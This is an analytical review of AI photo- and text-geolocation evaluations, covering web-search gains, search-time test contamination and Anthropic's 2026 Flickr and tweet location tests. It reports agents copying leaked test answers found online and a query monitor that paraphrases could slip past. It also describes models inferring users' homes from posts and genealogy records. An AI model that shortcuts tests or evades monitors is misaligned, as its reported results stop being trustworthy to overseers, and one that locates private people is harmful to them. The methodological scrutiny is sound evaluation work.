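Li, Jia and colleagues found a much smaller effect on Im2GPS3k, the public set of Flickr photos. A version of their model trained only to state coordinates placed 42.5% of the photos within 25 km. The final version, which could zoom and use both kinds of search, placed 48.3%. The share within 1 km rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, but the share within 750 km fell from 74.8% to 73.5%. The final version also received more training, so search may account for only part of the gain.

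In their comparison of individual tools, image search located 48% of photos within 25 km and text search located 42%. But every result for a single tool is an even whole percentage. A test on 50 photos would produce that pattern, which would be very unlikely with all 2,997. With 50 photos, the six-point difference would be only three photos.

Accuracy also depends on which search results a model accepts. In one case from *REVERSE*, an image search correctly identified a sculpture in Zuccotti Park, New York. The untrained model judged that the buildings looked more like Chicago's, searched again and chose Chicago. The trained model accepted the first result.

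### Finding test answers online during a test

Measuring how much search changes the results doesn't show whether the model found the test photo itself. This problem is easier to study with text questions, because a program can check whether a web page contains the question. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for six sets of medical questions in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. They distinguish results that only point to a site hosting the test, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that give the answer. In one example, an agent found the answer on the homework site Chegg and dropped its own reasoning.

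The worst affected set was MedMCQA. The agent Tongyi Deep Research found a page with the answer for 24% of the questions, and search raised its accuracy from 72% to 87%. When it found the answer without a close copy of the question, it was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 84.4% when its results merely pointed to a suspicious site. If it would otherwise have got 84.4% of the leaked questions right, the leaks added about three points:

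0.24 × (97.5 − 84.4) ≈ 3

By this estimate, most of the 15-point gain came from ordinary research. Leaked photos could have a larger effect, because a caption can greatly improve a model's accuracy within 1 km even when the model would have got the city right without it.

EarthWhere, LocationAgent and *REVERSE* give no comparable count, and in all three, web search may have been able to find the answers. EarthWhere's frames come from public videos that reveal the location, and Qian and colleagues describe no step to block those videos. LocationAgent's photos come from a public puzzle site. Li, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the image search in *REVERSE* did not exclude Flickr, but they saw no sign of leaks.

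Removing famous landmarks doesn't solve this. *GeoVista* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removed them from its test of models with web search because the models had probably seen them many times in training, but the remaining photos also came from the internet. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a median error of 0.8 km, and there was no run without search to show how much of that accuracy came from the photos themselves.

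Running a test offline, as Mao and colleagues did, prevents leaks but also legitimate searches. Blocking the site where a photo was published keeps search available but misses copies elsewhere. A tester can also filter the queries, as Anthropic did in a text test, or compare the images a search returns with the test photo and discard any matches. Qian and colleagues released their models' web queries, so others could check them for the source videos. Using unpublished photos is still the simplest solution.

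### Which photos gain most from search

The with-and-without comparisons give very different estimates. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Photos | Change within 1 km | Change within 200 km |
|---|---|---|
| EarthWhere, YouTube frames, average of six models | +9.7 | −2.5 |
| EarthWhere, Bilibili frames, average of six models | +0.7 | +1.7 |
| Im2GPS3k, *REVERSE* | +4.4 | +1.7 |
| CCL-Bench, LocationAgent | +52.3 | +35.7 |

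Web search adds between zero and ten points to accuracy within 1 km and changes accuracy within 200 km only slightly, except in LocationAgent, which used photos better suited to search and a more elaborate method. Individual models can gain far more, as o4-mini did. Search probably helps most with photos of a named business, a legible sign or an unusual building in a place with many web pages, if the model already has the right region. For an empty road or a random suburban street, it adds little and may replace a good guess with a bad one.

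## Anthropic's 2026 test on Flickr photos

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) examines how far AI models could help someone find people or guide weapons. In one test, models had to locate 6,000 photos without web search, "using only their own understanding of the world". Anthropic published the results on 10 September and concluded that the best models were approaching superhuman skill at locating outdoor photos.

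### The photos and the results

The photos came from YFCC100M, the public Flickr archive that is also the source of YFCC4k. Anthropic kept photos with permissive licences and precise geotags and removed images that nobody could locate, such as vector drawings and extreme close-ups. It then balanced the rest by continent.

| Model | Median distance error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
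| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

The first four are Claude models, and Kimi K3 is an open-weight model. With 6,000 photos, the shares within 1 km have margins of error of about one percentage point, so chance can't explain the gap between the Mythos models and Opus 5.

The choice of photos is a bigger source of uncertainty. Many unfiltered Flickr photos give almost no clue to their location. PIGEOTTO, a version of Haas and colleagues' PIGEON model for ordinary photos, had failures on one Flickr set that included pictures of a water bottle and a buoy at sea. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a linear formula could predict coordinates from the internal activity of open models. The formula worked best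 for landmarks, streets and buildings, and worst for close-ups of objects and food.

Anthropic doesn't state how many photos it removed. If it removed a fifth of them, and Mythos Preview would have missed all of those by more than 37 km, then 40% of the model's guesses on the unfiltered set would have been within 37 km, instead of half. Leaving out photos that nobody could locate is reasonable, but it means the medians can't be compared with results on unfiltered Flickr sets.

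Balancing by continent stops Europe and North America from dominating the results. But most of a continent's photos could still come from a few popular cities, which would favor models that do best at tourist spots. Locatelli and colleagues used the same archive but divided the world into much smaller areas and took at most five photos from each.

### Metadata, search and tools

Anthropic hid the geotags from the models and gave them no code tool to read a file's EXIF data. The models also had no web access, so they couldn't look up a shop's name or find the photo's Flickr page. Anthropic doesn't mention account context, but knowing where one user lived could hardly help with photos from every continent.

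The models also couldn't enlarge part of a photo, which may have lowered their scores. In one of Anthropic's examples, the main clue was the name of a pub, the Stag's Head. Mythos 5 correctly placed it in Cape Town. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 linked the name to a more famous Stag's Head in New Zealand. Sonnet chose Wellington, but Opus's reasoning became confused and it chose Melbourne. Both cities are more than 10,000 km from Cape Town.

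Anthropic attributes the Mythos models' large improvement over Opus 5 to better vision and knowledge of the world. The pub example fits this explanation, because Mythos 5 had to connect a common pub name with the right city. However, a model that had memorized the photo would have given the same answer.

### How much memorized photos could explain

Memorization was the main shortcut that the set-up did not prevent. *YFCC100M* (Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues, 2015) reports that all the photos in the archive were uploaded between 2004 and 2014. Thomee and colleagues also released a file that lists each photo's title, description, tags, page link and any coordinates. A model could have learned a location from the Flickr page, this file or a copy of the photo elsewhere. Permissive licences may increase the risk, because they allow other websites to reuse the photos, often with a caption.

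The published results put a rough limit on the effect. Suppose that a model always places a memorized photo within 1 km. Mythos Preview can then have memorized at most 23.7% of the photos. If m is the memorized share, the share of the other photos that it placed within 37 km is:

(0.50 − m) / (1 − m)

By this calculation, the model placed 44% of the unfamiliar photos within 37 km if it had memorized a tenth of the photos, and 34% even if it had memorized the full 23.7%. The limit doesn't cover vaguer memories, though. A model might remember only that a photo came from an album about Sydney, and guess the city centre, 10 km from the true location.

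Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 have almost equal medians, but Kimi placed 16.7% of the photos within 1 km, compared with 9.9% for Sonnet. Memorized images could produce this pattern by turning guesses in the right region into nearly exact ones, with little effect on the median. Detailed knowledge of famous places combined with weak knowledge of everywhere else could also produce it.

### The post-cutoff photos

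To address memorization, Anthropic also tested the models on images from after their knowledge cutoff and found a "similar distribution of results". It did not report the number of photos, their source, or any model's median or share within 1 km.

If Mythos Preview also had a median error of about 37 km on many new photos of the same difficulty, memorized images would explain little of its result on the old ones. Knowledge of places would still help with both sets, but it is part of the skill the test is meant to measure.

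How reassuring the check is depends on the size of the new set. The table shows roughly how much Mythos Preview's share of guesses within 1 km could drop by chance alone, and what share of the old photos would have to be memorized to cause a drop of that size.

| Post-cutoff photos | Drop that could be chance | Memorized share that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 points | 10% |
| 500 | 4 points | 5% |
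| 1,000 | 3 points | 4% |
| 6,000 | 1.5 points | 2% |

So with 1,000 new photos, "similar" results would be strong evidence against widespread memorization. With 100, they would leave room for a substantial effect.

These figures also assume that old and new photos are equally hard to locate. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) compared models' accuracy on new photos of Seoul, taken for the study, with their accuracy on Street View images. Most models did better on the new photos at the 0.1 km and 20 km thresholds, probably because the pictures were sharper and their text was clearer. Recent photos could similarly be easier to locate than Flickr photos from 2004 to 2014, which could hide a loss of accuracy from the lack of memorized images. But new photos may also show shops that opened after the cutoff, which would make them harder to locate.

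An older test shows how hard it is to separate these effects. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro named the right city for 79.2% of Street View images from 2014, 84.6% from 2019 and 82.5% from 2024. The 2024 images were too recent to be in the training data, and the researchers concluded that training data had a fairly small influence. But the models did worst on the oldest images, which they could have trained on. Something other than memorization, such as image quality, must therefore have affected the results at least as much.

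Postma and Ramalho tested Anthropic's claim on 52 unpublished photos and found Claude models among the best, which gives the claim some independent support. For the Mythos results, the main evidence against memorization is still Anthropic's one-sentence report of its own check.

### The recall probe in the text test

Anthropic tested recall more directly in a companion experiment on text. It used GeoText, a public 2010 collection of geotagged tweets by 9,475 pseudonymous users. Models read a week of a user's posts and had to work out where the user lived. Anthropic defined the home as the centre of the small cluster of points from which the user had sent the most tweets. The main test covered 1,697 users, and the models could search the web.

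To check whether the models had memorized the collection, Anthropic gave them the pseudonyms of 185 other users, without any posts, and asked the same question. The models' median errors were between 800 and 2,000 km. Always guessing New York City, where many of the users lived, would have given a median error of 677 km, so no model showed any sign of having memorized the collection as a whole.

The probe could have missed partial recall. If a model had recalled 20 of the 185 homes, its median error would have changed only modestly, but the share within 1 km would have risen to at least 11%. A pseudonym is also unlikely to prompt recall of a tweet, because a model could have memorized the original posts from Twitter, where they appeared under other names. A stricter probe would show the model a few of a user's posts that contain no clue to the location.

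Web search was the other way the models could have found the answers. A monitor blocked any query that contained a pseudonym or a word-for-word passage from a post, and the search logs showed no attempts to find the dataset. A paraphrase could still have got past the monitor, and the models could still do ordinary research. In one case, both Mythos models took a surname from a memorial post for a user's grandmother and looked it up in genealogical records. This led them to the family's metropolitan area, but their guesses were 87 to 95 km from the user's home.

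The median errors in the main test ranged from 20.1 km for Mythos Preview to 31.3 km for Sonnet 5, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York. At least one model reliably placed 135 of the users within 1 km of home. Anthropic then examined what had given them away:

| What explained the guess | Users |
|---|---|
| Named places, such as a dormitory, venue or street | 95 |
| Dialect, local events, sports teams and similar hints | 17 |
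| Mostly luck, such as living near a city centre that the model guessed | 23 |

This breakdown is further evidence about memorization. If a model had recalled a home without any clue in the posts, that user would probably be in the last group, which makes up only 1.4% of users in the main test. Recall could also have helped with some users in the other groups, but the models would have needed it less.

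### A similar probe for photos

The nearest equivalent for the Flickr test would be to give a model a photo's Flickr number without the picture and ask where the photo was taken. The archive lists the number alongside the coordinates, but the number gives no clue to the location. As with asking for a photo's title or photographer, a correct answer would be strong evidence of memorization, but a wrong answer would not be strong evidence against it.

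A better test would show the model only part of the picture. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023), researchers gave image models only the edge of a training picture and found that some could infer what was in the rest. Larger models memorized more. The researchers could even recover from a model which of two badger species a memorized photo showed, though the training labels did not distinguish them.

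A model can make a correct inference about a picture without having memorized it, since it may have learned which backgrounds usually go with which animals. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) explains how researchers separated memorization from such learned associations in CLIP. They trained a second model without the picture and measured how much better the first model did.

Retraining a Mythos model for this purpose would be very expensive, but Anthropic could use post-cutoff photos for the comparison instead. It could crop old and new photos to a strip of sky or pavement and ask the model for the location. If the model did clearly better on the old strips, it would probably be remembering those photos. The old and new strips would need to be similar in quality and come from similar places.

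Photos with wrong geotags offer another test of memorization. According to Thomee and colleagues, some coordinates in the archive came from GPS and users entered others by hand, so some are likely to be wrong. Suppose a photo clearly shows a pub in Cape Town, but the user who uploaded it tagged it in Johannesburg. A model that works from the scene should answer Cape Town, so one that answers Johannesburg has probably memorized the tag. Anthropic selected photos with precise geotags, which may have removed many mistagged photos from its test, but it could look for them in the rest of the archive.

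Anthropic could also examine the photos that a model placed within 1 km, as it did with the text users. Mythos Preview placed about 1,420 photos that accurately, but a sample would be enough. A legible street sign or a well-known building would explain a precise guess, but a precise guess for a photo of an ordinary field would be suspicious.

### Whether the models are close to superhuman

Anthropic had no human results for these photos, so it took its human figures from 458 GeoGuessr matches in which Haas and colleagues tested PIGEON against players. The players' median errors were 151 km in the Champion division, 174 km in Master and 1,714 km in Gold. Both Mythos models had much smaller errors than the Champion players, and Opus 5's error was roughly the same as the Master players'.

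The model and the people were tested on different pictures, which is a separate problem from the shortcuts. If Mythos Preview had memorized some photos, its 37.0 km would understate its error on new ones. The difference in pictures doesn't affect that figure, but if the human figures are a poor match for the Flickr photos, they don't show how the model compares with people.

Anthropic acknowledges that the players saw Street View scenes and that the Flickr photos are much more varied. It also notes that players could turn and move around in the scene, while the models got a single picture. In one comparison by Haas and colleagues, giving their model four images covering the whole panorama instead of one reduced its median error from 131.1 to 60.8 km.

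Other differences favoured the models. Once PIGEON had guessed, a human opponent might have only 15 seconds left. The rounds also became harder as a match went on, which is why PIGEON's error was larger in these matches than on an ordinary sample of Street View scenes. The Champion players might have had a median error below 151 km with easier scenes and more time. Anthropic had also removed the photos that seemed impossible to locate.

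Nobody knows how well the players would have done on Flickr photos. PIGEON had a median error of 44 km on the ordinary Street View sample, while PIGEOTTO's was 333 km and 383 km on two unfiltered Flickr sets. Part of this gap comes from their different training data and PIGEOTTO's use of a single image, but it is still far larger than the fourfold gap between Mythos Preview and the Champion players. Results from two different sets of pictures therefore can't show which of them is better.

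PIGEON had also beaten Champion players in the matches that supplied the human figures. An AI system had therefore outperformed top players at GeoGuessr before 2026, though PIGEON was built for that task and the Claude models are general-purpose. In Mao and colleagues' comparison on championship scenes, the older Claude Opus 4.8 still scored below the better of the two finalists' guesses.

Anthropic's results make superhuman skill plausible for the Mythos models, but they don't establish it. In a direct test, Champion players would locate a few hundred of the same still photos, with enough time and no web search. Using photos from after the models' training cutoff would also prevent the models from relying on memorized images.
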